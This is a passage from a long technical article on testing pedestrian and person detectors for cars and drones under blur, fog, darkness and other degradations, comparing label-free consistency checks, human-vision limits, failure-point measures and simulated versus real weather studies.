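| Construction zone | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Elsewhere | 2 of 20 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
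| All | 38 of 80 (48%) | 102 of 920 (11%) |

Within each type of place, clothing makes no difference, even though the bottom row makes yellow clothing look like a serious problem. The trouble must therefore come from something else about construction zones. If the developer collected thousands of pictures of people in yellow raincoats, the detector might not improve at all.

She could test her explanation by recolouring the vests in the same frames and running the detector again. If the scores don't change, the colour isn't the cause. Ansys suggests a similar check for stop signs. An analyst who suspects that leafy backgrounds interfere with detection can use the software to find other stop signs in front of trees and check whether the detector finds them consistently.

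The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, drove three production cars at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 didn't slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective strips that marked its moving limbs. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its trials. David Kidd, who led the study, thought the strips had probably confused the sensors, but Carrier Management (2025) reports that it isn't clear why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled. As in Koopman's case, clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see seems to have had the opposite effect on a machine, but the failures differ because IIHS put the strips on black clothing and tested whole braking systems.

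### Lost boxes that were never people

The reflection in the shop window got the same red mark as the child. For the reflection, the detector did better on the blurred frame because it stopped reporting a person who wasn't there.

False positives that disappear under blur can make up a large share of the marks even when the detector is precise. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 boxes are on people and 30 are false positives. If a slight blur removes 3% of the correct boxes and half of the false ones, it removes about 29 correct boxes and 15 false ones, so about a third of the red marks contain no person. False positives are worth finding too, since they can make a car brake for no reason, but they need a different remedy. Someone has to look at each marked frame to tell the false positives from the missed people.

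Checking the marked detections takes time, though far less than labelling everything. With two people per frame, an hour of video at 30 frames per second contains about 216,000 detections. If the software marks 3% of them and the analyst spends ten seconds on each, she finishes in 18 hours, compared with 600 hours for checking them all. Ansys claims that SCADE Vision finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual analysis. That is plausible, but it is the vendor's own figure, and Ansys doesn't describe a test behind it. The figure also doesn't measure how many problems the software misses.

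### People missed in both runs

The worker in the yellow vest is the most worrying person in the table, and the comparison gives no sign of him. Manoharan and colleagues' own mathematics shows why. Suppose a detector finds a particular person in each altered copy with probability $p$, independently of the other copies. The chance that two copies give the same result is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

The chance that two copies of a frame give the same result is 0.82 whether the detector finds the person 90% of the time or 10% of the time. A detector that never finds the person is perfectly consistent. Manoharan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving a pair of copies a score of zero if they have no matching boxes. That penalises a detector that finds nothing, but it doesn't help if the detector finds four people in the frame and always misses the fifth. The rule also gives an empty road a score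 of zero.

In the earlier example of 1,000 labelled people, the detector missed 110 of them in the clean images, and a very slight blur removed 25 boxes and added 5. Without labels, the tester would see those 30 changes. The 5 new boxes would show her 5 of the people missed in the clean images, but she would have no sign of the other 105.

Neighbouring frames can reveal some of the people a detector misses. If someone has a box for ten frames, none for the next four and then a box again, she was almost certainly there throughout. But if the detector misses a worker from the moment he comes into view until the car has passed, there is no gap to notice. Finding him requires other evidence, such as a second detector, a lidar sensor or a human who watches a random sample of the video.

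For the same reason, an analyst can't calculate a miss rate from the number of marked frames. A detector that missed almost everyone would have very few boxes to lose when the footage is blurred, so very few frames would be marked.

### Estimating a detector's score without labels

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate a detector's overall score (mAP) on new images from the boxes it produces. They describe the method, called PCR, in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*.

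Many detectors first produce a cluster of overlapping candidate boxes for each object, then keep the highest-scoring box and discard the rest. PCR compares the kept boxes with the discarded ones. This takes only one run on each image, so "consistency" here doesn't refer to clean and blurred copies. The method uses two measures:

- Reliability is high when confident boxes are surrounded by other confident candidates. It goes with a high mAP.
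- Consistency is high when a low-confidence box closely matches the area its discarded candidates cover. It goes with a low mAP, because a detector that keeps returning to a place without much confidence is often looking at background.

The estimate is a weighted sum of their averages over the images, $S^R$ for reliability and $S^C$ for consistency:

$$\widehat{\text{mAP}}=w_0+w_1S^C+w_2S^R$$

To find the weights, Yoo and colleagues need labelled images on which the detector's performance ranges from good to bad. They get this range by applying ten kinds of degradation to the images at five levels. They fit the weights on all their datasets except one, then estimate the mAP on the undegraded images in the remaining dataset. A user therefore needs other labelled images but doesn't have to label her new footage.

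For pedestrians, they tested four detectors on nine datasets. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true mAP, in points. For comparison, the last column shows the error from ignoring the new images and guessing the detector's average mAP on the other eight datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector (backbone) | Average error, PCR | Largest error, PCR | Average error, guessing |
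|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 3.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| RetinaNet (Swin) | 3.7 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 5.5 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin) | 4.9 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

PCR is more accurate than the guess for every detector, but the improvement is large only in the first row. Most of the true scores are between 12 and 36, so an error of 4 or 5 points is substantial. The errors are also hard to predict. On the same crowd dataset, the estimate was off by 0.4 points for one detector and 15.3 for another.

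Yoo and colleagues also fitted the weights on a second collection of images, which had stronger and more artificial alterations, and the errors were smaller. Averaged over both collections, PCR's error was 3.6 points. The averages for five older methods ranged from 6.0 to 7.6, so none of them did better than the guess.

The estimates can be much worse on difficult images. Yoo and colleagues tested this only for vehicles, using each detector's lowest-scoring tenth of the images, and the average error rose to 13 points. Fitting the weights only on very low-scoring datasets reduced it to 5.6 points, but a user without labels wouldn't know to switch to those weights. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general obstacle: models tend to be too confident in their outputs, especially when some classes are much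 rarer than others. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recalibrate the confidence for each class before estimating performance.

An estimated mAP also doesn't show which people the detector missed. If a developer only wants an average score for footage she already has, labelling a random sample of 250 frames is probably a better use of her time, since it takes about a day even at two minutes per frame. Label-free estimates make more sense for a fleet in daily use, where conditions may change before anyone finishes labelling.

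## How much degradation should a detector withstand?

A tester needs a standard to decide whether missing 40% of the people in a set of blurred photographs is bad. It is best to set that standard before the test, because a developer who has seen the results will be tempted to place the limit just below the level of degradation at which the detector first fails.

### Using human vision as the limit

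In 2020, Hu and colleagues at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo argued that a detector should tolerate any change to an image that wouldn't alter what a person perceives. As an example, they took a street photograph and added noise that a formula predicted people wouldn't notice. The detector YOLOv4 then labeled a road sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original. Even the improvement is a problem, because invisible noise shouldn't determine whether a detector finds a car.

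People also recognise objects through frost and heavy blur, but it is harder to predict how much of either makes them fail. Hu, Salay and colleagues measured this in experiments with about 2,000 people (*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, 2022).

They first needed a scale for the damage. The software's own settings won't do, because brightening that washes out a bright photograph can reveal details in a dark one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered copy. For changes that visibly lower the quality, they defined the visual change as

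$$\Delta_v=1-\text{VIF}$$

This is close to 0 for a copy that has lost very little and 1 for a copy that has lost everything.

The researchers altered 1,000 photographs for each of eight kinds of change, by amounts spread over the whole scale. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each altered photograph, and a different five judged its original. The researchers then sorted the answers by $\Delta_v$ and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse than on the originals.

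For frost, that point was 0.84. A model that recognises cars should therefore be as accurate on photographs with frost up to 0.84 as on clean ones.

Whether people do "significantly worse" depends on how many answers there are. Each kind of change had 5,000 answers on altered photographs. If we split these into 20 equal groups, and people answer correctly for 95% of the originals, a drop of 2 percentage points within a group could easily go undetected. A drop that size hardly matters for most purposes, but it is large for a system that should miss fewer than one person in 1,000.

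### Staying correct and keeping the earlier answer

The experiments give two limits for each kind of change. Up to one of them, people are as accurate as before. Up to the other, they give the same answers as before, whether or not those answers are right. These are six of the eight pairs:

| Change | Limit for staying correct | Limit for keeping the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
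| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The limits for contrast are far apart, possibly because people began to change their answers, but the new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelled out.

Likewise, if blur makes a person detector miss 15 people it found before and find 15 it had missed, it stays as correct as before, but its answers change. Checking for changed answers needs no labels but, as with Hologram, can't reveal people the detector misses in both the original and degraded images.

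Both requirements compare a model with itself. A detector that finds only 20 of 100 people, and finds the same 20 after blurring, satisfies both. A developer therefore also has to set a minimum detection rate for clean images.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found that none satisfied either requirement with 95% confidence. But a classifier could fail even if its accuracy barely dropped. Gaussian noise within the human limit lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The test required 95% confidence that there was no drop at all, so a classifier that the noise didn't affect would pass only about one time in 20, when by luck it did noticeably better on the noisy images. Allowing a small drop would make more sense. By the same calculation, we can be 95% confident that ResNet-50 loses less than 1.5 percentage points.

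The limits also apply only to the kind of images that people judged. On a set of much smaller, blurrier images, the limit for staying correct fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression. The car limits are therefore unsuitable for distant pedestrians. Hu and colleagues leave experiments on object detection to future work.

### Is matching people the right goal?

The experiments show each image for only 200 milliseconds because a detector makes one quick pass over one image, and longer viewing would give participants an advantage. But a driver watches the road continuously. If she sees a man walk behind a parked van, she expects him to come out on the other side. The experiments therefore underestimate what a driver can see, and a detector that meets the limit could still miss people she would notice. A fairer test for a car would show participants short clips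 and let the detector use several frames too. For a drone, participants would need more time, because finding a 30-pixel hiker in a 4,000-pixel photograph involves searching.

Buyers of an automated car may also expect it to see better than they do at night. The human limit allows for this if we treat it as a minimum. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, provide some evidence that machines can exceed it. They compared 21 classifiers with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image change. Three classifiers were more accurate than people under very heavy Gaussian noise, where $\Delta_v$ was above 0.85.

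No classifier matched human accuracy over the whole range, however, and the gap was largest for blur. Shen and colleagues measure how close a model comes to people with

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}$$

Here $A^h$ is people's average accuracy over the full range of visual change, and $A^{h>m}$ is their average lead over the model, counting the lead as zero wherever the model is better. A good result in heavy noise therefore can't make up for a poor one in light noise. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52 for frost and 0.57 for one kind of blur; a score of 1 would mean it was at least as accurate as people throughout the range.

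The most serious objection is that human drivers hit pedestrians too, so equal performance may not be safe enough. A detector could also match drivers on average but make very different mistakes, such as missing people in yellow clothing, whom drivers see particularly well. A driver who can't see in fog usually knows it and slows down, but a detector that finds nobody gives the car no reason to brake. So meeting the human limit is good evidence that a detector uses the image well, but not that the car is safe.

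### Is it the detector or the camera?

If a human viewer or a second detector can find someone the first detector missed in the same degraded image, the developer can try retraining or a different model. If the image no longer contains enough information to find that person, more training won't help, and the developer needs a better camera, more light or a lower flight.

The tester has to check that the other viewer really found her. Someone who has just seen the clean photograph will "see" the woman in the blurred one because he knows where she is. He should therefore look only at degraded images, some of them empty. Suppose he sees 40 with a person and 40 without:

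| Viewer | Says "person" when there is one | Says "person" when there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| B | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Viewer A can evidently see people in these images, while Viewer B is mostly guessing, even though he is right about as many people. A second detector needs the same check, because a detector that draws boxes all over the frame will cover some people by chance.

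If nobody finds her, that doesn't prove the image is useless, because the three classifiers that outperformed people in heavy noise were using information that people couldn't. When the damage is simulated, it is also unclear whether a real camera would have reached its limit. At dusk, a real camera could keep its shutter open for longer, which would collect more light but increase motion blur. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce that adjustment.

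### Setting a point at which to stop

A developer can also set a limit without deciding whether the camera or the model is at fault. She specifies how well the detector must perform, such as finding 95% of pedestrians at the car's stopping distance, and tests it in steadily worse conditions. The car must not rely on the detector in conditions where it falls below that level.

Measuring how much degradation a detector can withstand requires tests at many strengths, because the detector can fail at a strength between two fixed levels. Shen and colleagues found that the five levels of motion blur in ImageNet-C covered only a third of the range of visual change.

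Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the failure point directly. They add simulated weather or lighting to a photograph in steps of 2.5%, from nothing to the maximum, and run the detector at each step. The first failure is the lowest strength $i$ at which the detector's output $M$ no longer matches its output on the clean photograph $x$:

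$$\text{FFC}(x)=\min\{i : M(x)\not\approx M(\phi(x,i))\}$$

Here $\phi(x,i)$ is the photograph with the effect added at strength $i$, and the outputs match if the object's class is the same and the boxes overlap enough. The average over all photographs is the detector's score. If detectors never recovered at higher strengths after failing once, a binary search could find the failure point in about six runs instead of up to 40. Pettersen and Zhu don't assume this, so they try every step in order.

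One study tested four detectors on 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, with seven weather and lighting effects. Faster R-CNN lasted until the effects reached 71.9% of their maximum strength on average, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2. Tolerance also varied by effect. YOLOv11s lasted to 90.5% for darkness, 61.1% for fog and 40.3% for rain, but only 25.0% for brightening and 15.1% for snow.

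All the detectors were tested on the same altered images, so the comparison also helps to separate the camera's limits from the detectors' limits. Faster R-CNN still detected people in every photograph, even at the strongest brightening, so the images probably still contained enough information to detect people when YOLOv11s failed at 25%.

These results illustrate the method, but they are less useful for deciding how much degradation should make a car stop. Like the requirement to keep the earlier answer, the method counts any change from the clean result as a "failure", even if the change corrects a mistake. It also uses only the best-recognised object in each photograph, which may be a large car that the detector still finds after it has lost the person beside it. This could help explain why the detectors do so well in the dark, while those in *AegisBench* found nobody at its strongest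 darkness level. The snow results are also doubtful because every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5% of snow and then gradually recovered, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the simulation.

The average is also a poor choice for the stopping point. Faster R-CNN failed at 70% fog on average, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on the detector in thicker fog can be dangerous, but it will already have failed on many photographs before 70%. If the failure points followed a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 25% (close to Detectron2's spread in fog), the detector would fail on half of the photographs before 70% and on one in 20 before about 29%. For safety, the limit should be much nearer to 29%. Pettersen and Zhu agree that the average may have to be combined with the spread.

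### Turning the limit into visibility and speed

A car can't measure "70% fog". Pettersen and Zhu say developers would need to convert these percentages into physical units, such as visibility for fog and millimetres per hour for rain.

Fog is fairly easy to convert if the test used the scattering formula. Suppose a detector finds enough pedestrians as long as they keep at least 40% of their contrast, and the car must detect them at distance $d$. The thickest acceptable fog then has $e^{-\beta d}=0.4$. Since visibility is $2.996/\beta$, the lowest acceptable visibility is

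$$V=\frac{2.996}{-\ln 0.4}\,d\approx 3.3\,d$$

Vassilev and colleagues use a stopping distance of 26 m at 30 miles per hour on a dry road, so the car would need a visibility of about 85 m. At 15 miles per hour, the reaction distance halves and the braking distance falls to a quarter, which gives a stopping distance of about 10 m and a minimum visibility of 33 m. On wet asphalt at 30 miles per hour, the stopping distance is 51 m and the minimum visibility rises to 167 m.

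So the limit should combine weather and speed. The calculation leaves out that a closer pedestrian also looks larger, which should help the slower car further.

### What should happen past that point?

When the fog gets too thick for the car's speed, the obvious response is to slow down, which restores the safety margin. If the car can't slow down enough to be safe, it should stop out of traffic, because a car stopped in its lane in fog is itself a hazard.

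A car that needs ten seconds to pull over from 30 miles per hour can travel up to 134 m, and it relies on the same detector all the way. The degradation limit therefore has to be set well below the level at which the detector fails. Handing control to a human driver doesn't fully solve this, because the driver needs time to take over and may not see any better in the fog. After stopping, the car should resume only when conditions are clearly better than the limit, or it will keep stopping and starting in patchy fog.

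Past the limit, a drone can return to base or fly lower. More importantly, the system should mark the area as unsearched in its report, so that the search team can send people on foot or come back with a thermal camera.

### Detectors that recognise degraded images

All of this works only if the system can detect that it has passed the limit. The detector's confidence is an unreliable guide because each score belongs to a box, so when the detector finds no boxes, there are no scores to check. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, adds a small network that assesses the image separately from the boxes.

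1. The network takes features from several layers of the detector's backbone and compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z$, scaled to length 1.
2. During training, it sees different photographs with the same combination of damage, such as blur followed by noise, and learns to give them similar lists. It learns to give photographs with different damage different lists. The numbers thus come to describe the damage more than the scene.
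3. The researchers average the lists for clean photographs to get a reference point, $\mu$.
4. In use, the network scores each image by its distance from that reference, $S=1-z\cdot\mu$, and raises a warning if the score exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on clean images, according to how many false warnings she will accept.

The training requires no examples of missed people. The addition takes 0.67 milliseconds per image and increases total processing time by about 4%.

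The researchers measured how often a random degraded image scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%. With YOLOv10 on COCO photographs containing a mix of degradations, this happened 89% of the time at the mildest of five levels and 97% at the strongest. The best signal from detectors' own outputs reached 78% at the strongest level. An ordinary classifier trained to separate clean from degraded images reached 85% at the mildest level and 90% at the strongest, so much of the advantage comes from training on degraded images.

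If the threshold accepts 95% of clean images, the network misses 26% of images at the mildest level of degradation and 9% at the strongest. The other 5% of clean images trigger false warnings. For video at 30 frames a second, that could mean 1.5 false warnings a second, so a vehicle would have to combine the scores of many frames. The method scores each frame separately, and the researchers haven't tested it on sequences.

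Real weather is harder to recognise. On three driving datasets, the network ranked images of heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog above clear ones in 64% to 91% of pairs. Adding simulated weather to its training raised this to between 72% and 97%. The network would probably score lower in a car, because the researchers left out images in which the weather was hard to see. Without weather training, it scored 51% on light snow, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

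It also barely detects moderate darkness. In a separate test of individual degradations, it scored between 49% and 51% at the first four levels of darkening and 98% at the fifth. A drone could miss many people at dusk before the warning came on, so the simple light sensor that Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest would be a useful addition.

Neither a warning nor its absence shows whether the detector has found everyone in an image. Across 24 kinds of degradation at five levels, those that the network recognised more easily tended to reduce detection more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But in another set of tests, the network's average score for Gaussian noise and defocus blur mostly fell as the level increased. If a developer tries to set the threshold exactly where her detector stops being safe, a moderately noisy image could therefore trigger the warning when a much noisier one doesn't.

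## Do failures on degraded images predict failures in real fog and darkness?

A simulated test can mislead in two ways. It can add artefacts that no real camera would record. For example, a faulty depth map can leave a clear background behind a foggy street, and the detector may fail because of that artefact instead of the fog. The test can also leave out effects that occur in real conditions. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out that in real fog, moisture condenses on the lens and causes blur and distortion that the haze formula doesn't include. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists wet roads, reflections in glass, ice, dirty windscreens and moving wipers. Many of these occur together on a wet night, when people also put up hoods and umbrellas and oncoming headlights dazzle the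 camera.

Degraded images can make a test too hard, as well as too easy, when they leave out features of real conditions. A darkened daytime photograph lacks the light that street lamps and headlights give at night. Simulated snowfall may lack the white ground that makes a dark coat stand out. In *t-RAIN* (2023), snow was the easiest weather for detecting pedestrians in real photographs and the hardest in images from a generative model. This result is only weak evidence about degraded copies of photographs, but it shows how much simulated and real weather can differ.

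Making simulated weather look more realistic doesn't necessarily make it a better substitute for real weather. *CrowdCC* adjusts its rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real bad-weather photographs, but warns that this doesn't show whether robustness rankings carry over. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 22 people compared two kinds of simulated fog and preferred the same one in 93% of 440 judgements. Training with that fog gave no significant advantage on real foggy images, although the training comparison used the same depth model for both kinds, which removed one of the visible differences between them.

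### What a prediction could mean

Suppose three detectors have these results in simulated and real fog:

| Detector | Recall, simulated fog | Recall, real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The simulation ranks the detectors in the same order as tests in real fog do, which is all a buyer needs to choose between them. But detector A misses 60% of people in the simulation and only 30% in real fog, so a developer who used the simulated figures to set a speed limit in fog would set it too low. The table also doesn't show whether the people A misses in real fog are among those it misses in the simulation, which matters to a developer who wants to fix the cause.

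To check whether degraded images predict how detectors rank in real fog, a tester needs to run many detectors on both kinds of images. To check whether they predict how much detection worsens, she needs images taken in real fog of known density and clear images that are equally difficult in every other way. To check whether they predict which people a detector misses, she has to photograph the same people in the same positions with and without the fog.

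### Do simulated tests rank models correctly?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test on a large scale in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* Their models do semantic segmentation, which means they label every pixel as, for example, "road", "sky" or "person" instead of drawing boxes around objects. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for the street-scene test, all trained on Cityscapes.

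The researchers ran these models on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C degradations at level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then ran the same models on *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which compares labelled areas the way IoU compares boxes and averages over all classes.

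They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the simulated scores accounts for.

| Simulated degradation | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
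| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated degradations are a reliable proxy for real ones on average, though some individual ones are not. Each model's worst score across the 15 simulated degradations predicted its performance in real conditions slightly better than its average score did.

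The low figures for fog and night apply only to the simulations the study tested. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, and its brightness change makes images brighter, so it is an odd stand-in for night. The study didn't test fog that thickens with distance or darkening based on camera physics. The figures are also imprecise. If we treat the 26 models as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost. Many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger, and frost may have predicted real fog better than simulated fog did partly by luck.

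The high overall correlation is also imperfect evidence, because a better model tends to do better on all images. Its simulated and real scores would rise together even if the simulation captured nothing specific about weather. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accounts for this by measuring how far each model exceeds the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts. By that measure, robustness to some simulated changes predicted robustness to real ones better than others did, but no simulated change correlated highly with all the real ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of degradations predict real robustness much better than others. Both papers study image classifiers.

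The bigger problem for person detection is that segmentation is scored by pixel. A pedestrian 200 pixels tall covers about 100 times as many pixels as one 20 pixels tall, so a model can miss every distant pedestrian with little change even in its score for the "person" class. That score is averaged with those for roads, buildings and other classes. The correlation of 0.759 is encouraging, but it is therefore weak evidence that simulated tests rank person detectors correctly. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests detectors as well, but its comparison with real weather also uses a segmentation score.

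In one small comparison, though, a developer who relied on tests in simulated fog would have picked the wrong detector for real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* trained versions of a detector on clear images, on simulated fog of one density, and on simulated fog of mixed densities. In simulated fog, the clear-trained version's performance dropped noticeably, while the two fog-trained versions did about equally well. On real foggy photographs, the clear-trained version scored highest, with an mAP of 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the single-density version and 0.059 for the mixed-density version. However, all three scores are very low. A detector trained on real fog from the same source as the photographs reached 0.255 on that source's test images, so differences such as the camera and the streets may have mattered more than the fog.

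### Do they predict the size of the loss?

Real fog is hard to test on because, as *FogDrive* (2026) explains, it comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scenery, the photographer can't choose its density, and there is usually no clear view of the same scene. Real fog datasets are also often small. Foggy Driving, one of the test sets in *D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2024), has 101 images containing 269 people, though RTTS, another real fog dataset, has 4,322 images.

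Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, report results for people separately. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on *ACDC* without retraining. This is the recall for people:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.446 | 0.395 | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.251 |
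| YOLOv8m | 0.544 | 0.458 | 0.414 | 0.481 | 0.317 |
| YOLO11m | 0.552 | 0.454 | 0.421 | 0.473 | 0.362 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.592 | 0.529 | 0.482 | 0.557 | 0.390 |
| DETR | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.436 | 0.529 | 0.310 |

Compared with clear daylight, the detectors find 34–44% fewer people at night, 19–24% fewer in rain, 4–18% fewer in fog and 4–14% fewer in snow. Average precision for people falls by similar amounts, 35–49% at night and 9–13% in fog. The rows aren't a fair ranking of the detectors, because the detectors make very different numbers of false alarms. About two-thirds of Faster R-CNN's "person" boxes on the clear images have nobody in them.

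The clear images come from a different dataset, so the drops mix the effects of weather with those of different streets and cameras. For example, all five detectors have a higher average precision for buses in fog than in clear weather, though fog surely doesn't make buses easier to see. Chance probably contributes too, since the fog images contain only 23 buses. They contain only 238 people, which gives each recall figure a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even if we treat the people as independent. DETR's drop of 2.4 points in fog could therefore easily be chance.

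Photographing the same route in clear weather seems to solve this, and *ACDC* includes such images. But Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found that a detector trained on all of its conditions scored higher in fog than in clear weather:

| Condition | Average precision, all classes |
|---|---|
| Fog | 53.0 |
| Snow | 47.0 |
| Rain | 36.1 |
| Clear | 32.3 |
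| Night | 25.6 |

Shapiro and colleagues found that the clear images contained more small and difficult objects, since the traffic differed even though the road was the same. *SAMFusion* (2025) describes a similar effect in its snow and fog images, where fewer road users make the task easier. The *ACDC* photographers also changed the camera's position, mounting it in front of the windscreen for clear and night images but behind the windscreen for fog, rain and snow.

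A fair comparison therefore has to match not only the place but also the number of people, their size in the image and how much of them is hidden, or correct for the differences. Suppose a detector finds 80% of large pedestrians and 30% of small ones in both clear and foggy weather. If 50% of the pedestrians in the clear images are large, compared with 80% in the foggy images, its overall recall rises from 55% in clear weather to 70% in fog. Comparing pedestrians of similar size would remove this false improvement.

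Comparing day and night within one dataset avoids some of these problems, because the cameras and labelling rules differ less. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021), the older detector YOLOv3 scored 38% lower at night on the Waymo and NuScenes driving datasets and 47% lower on A\*3D. These scores aren't specific to people, but the drops are close to the 35–49% that Mahin and colleagues measured for people. The two comparisons have different flaws but agree fairly well, so a loss of roughly 40% at night seems a reasonable estimate for detectors on cars.

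Simulated darkness can reduce recall far more. At the mildest of the three levels that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested, detectors lost 52–79% of their recall on the lower-altitude drone footage, and at the strongest they lost all of it. The drone footage shows different people from a different angle, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the simulation. But the simulation dims everything by the same factor, while headlights and often street lamps light the scene around a real car at night. Zero recall in the simulation is therefore not a good estimate of recall on a city street after dark.

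For fog, even this rough comparison isn't possible without knowing the visibility in the real photographs. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, simulated fog lowered the score by 17% at 600 m visibility and by 49% at 150 m. Almost any loss between those figures in real fog would match some level of the simulation.

Measurements in controlled weather can correct a simulation. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, measured pedestrian detection at several intensities of rain and fog, using radar and lidar instead of cameras. Their physical model left out effects such as droplets on the sensor and changes in how strongly pedestrians reflect the signal. Adjusting it with a few measurements made its predictions more accurate. This should also work for cameras, though a developer would have to repeat the measurements for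 each type of camera and lens cover.

### Two people out of 759

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested their YOLOv11 detector on real night images from VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs. They took the 300 darkest images from one VisDrone test set and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. They had trained the detector on SARD, the lower-altitude footage, and did not retrain it or change its threshold. It found 2 of the 759 people, a recall of 0.3%. In simulated darkness on SARD, it found 0.7% of people at the middle level and nobody at the strongest.

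The two results agree, and a search team has good reason to distrust this detector at night. But the check doesn't show that darkness caused the failure. SARD shows people in open terrain, while the VisDrone night scenes are urban and artificially lit, and people appear at different sizes in the two datasets. The detector might have missed nearly all the VisDrone pedestrians in daylight too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge this and name a matched daytime test on VisDrone as the first check to add.

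If the detector found 60% of people in similar daytime VisDrone scenes, night-time conditions would explain almost all of the loss. If it found 2%, most of the failure would come from the change of scene, and the agreement with the simulation would be largely a coincidence. The tester could also darken the daytime images with the simulation and compare the result with the real night images, which would test the simulation without switching datasets.

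Agreement between results this close to zero is also weak evidence that the simulation predicts real failures. Recall will be near zero on any photographs that are hard enough, whatever the reason, and in any simulation that is strong enough. If a detector misses everyone in both tests, the missed people will match, and two detectors that find nobody can't be ranked. Milder conditions, in which the detector still finds about half of the people, would make the comparison more informative.

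### Do the same people disappear?

None of these comparisons uses images of the same people in both clear conditions and real fog or darkness. Such images are nearly impossible to capture on an ordinary road, because pedestrians have moved by the time the fog arrives. Driving simulators can replay a scene in different weather with everyone in the same place, and *FogDrive* contains about 660 scenes recorded this way. But the fog in these scenes is also simulated, so they can't show how well simulated fog matches real fog.

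A fog chamber with mannequins would make the experiment possible. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used a 30 m long chamber in Clermont-Ferrand with continuously adjustable visibility. It placed three differently dressed mannequins in the fog, but only to compare the cameras visually. Its measurements came from reflectance targets, so they don't include a miss rate for people.

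A tester could photograph mannequins at 100 combinations of position and clothing in clear air, add simulated fog to those photographs, and then fill the chamber with real fog of the same visibility. If the detector found all 100 in the clear images, the results might be:

| | Missed in real fog | Found in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulated fog | 32 | 8 |
| Found in simulated fog | 8 | 52 |

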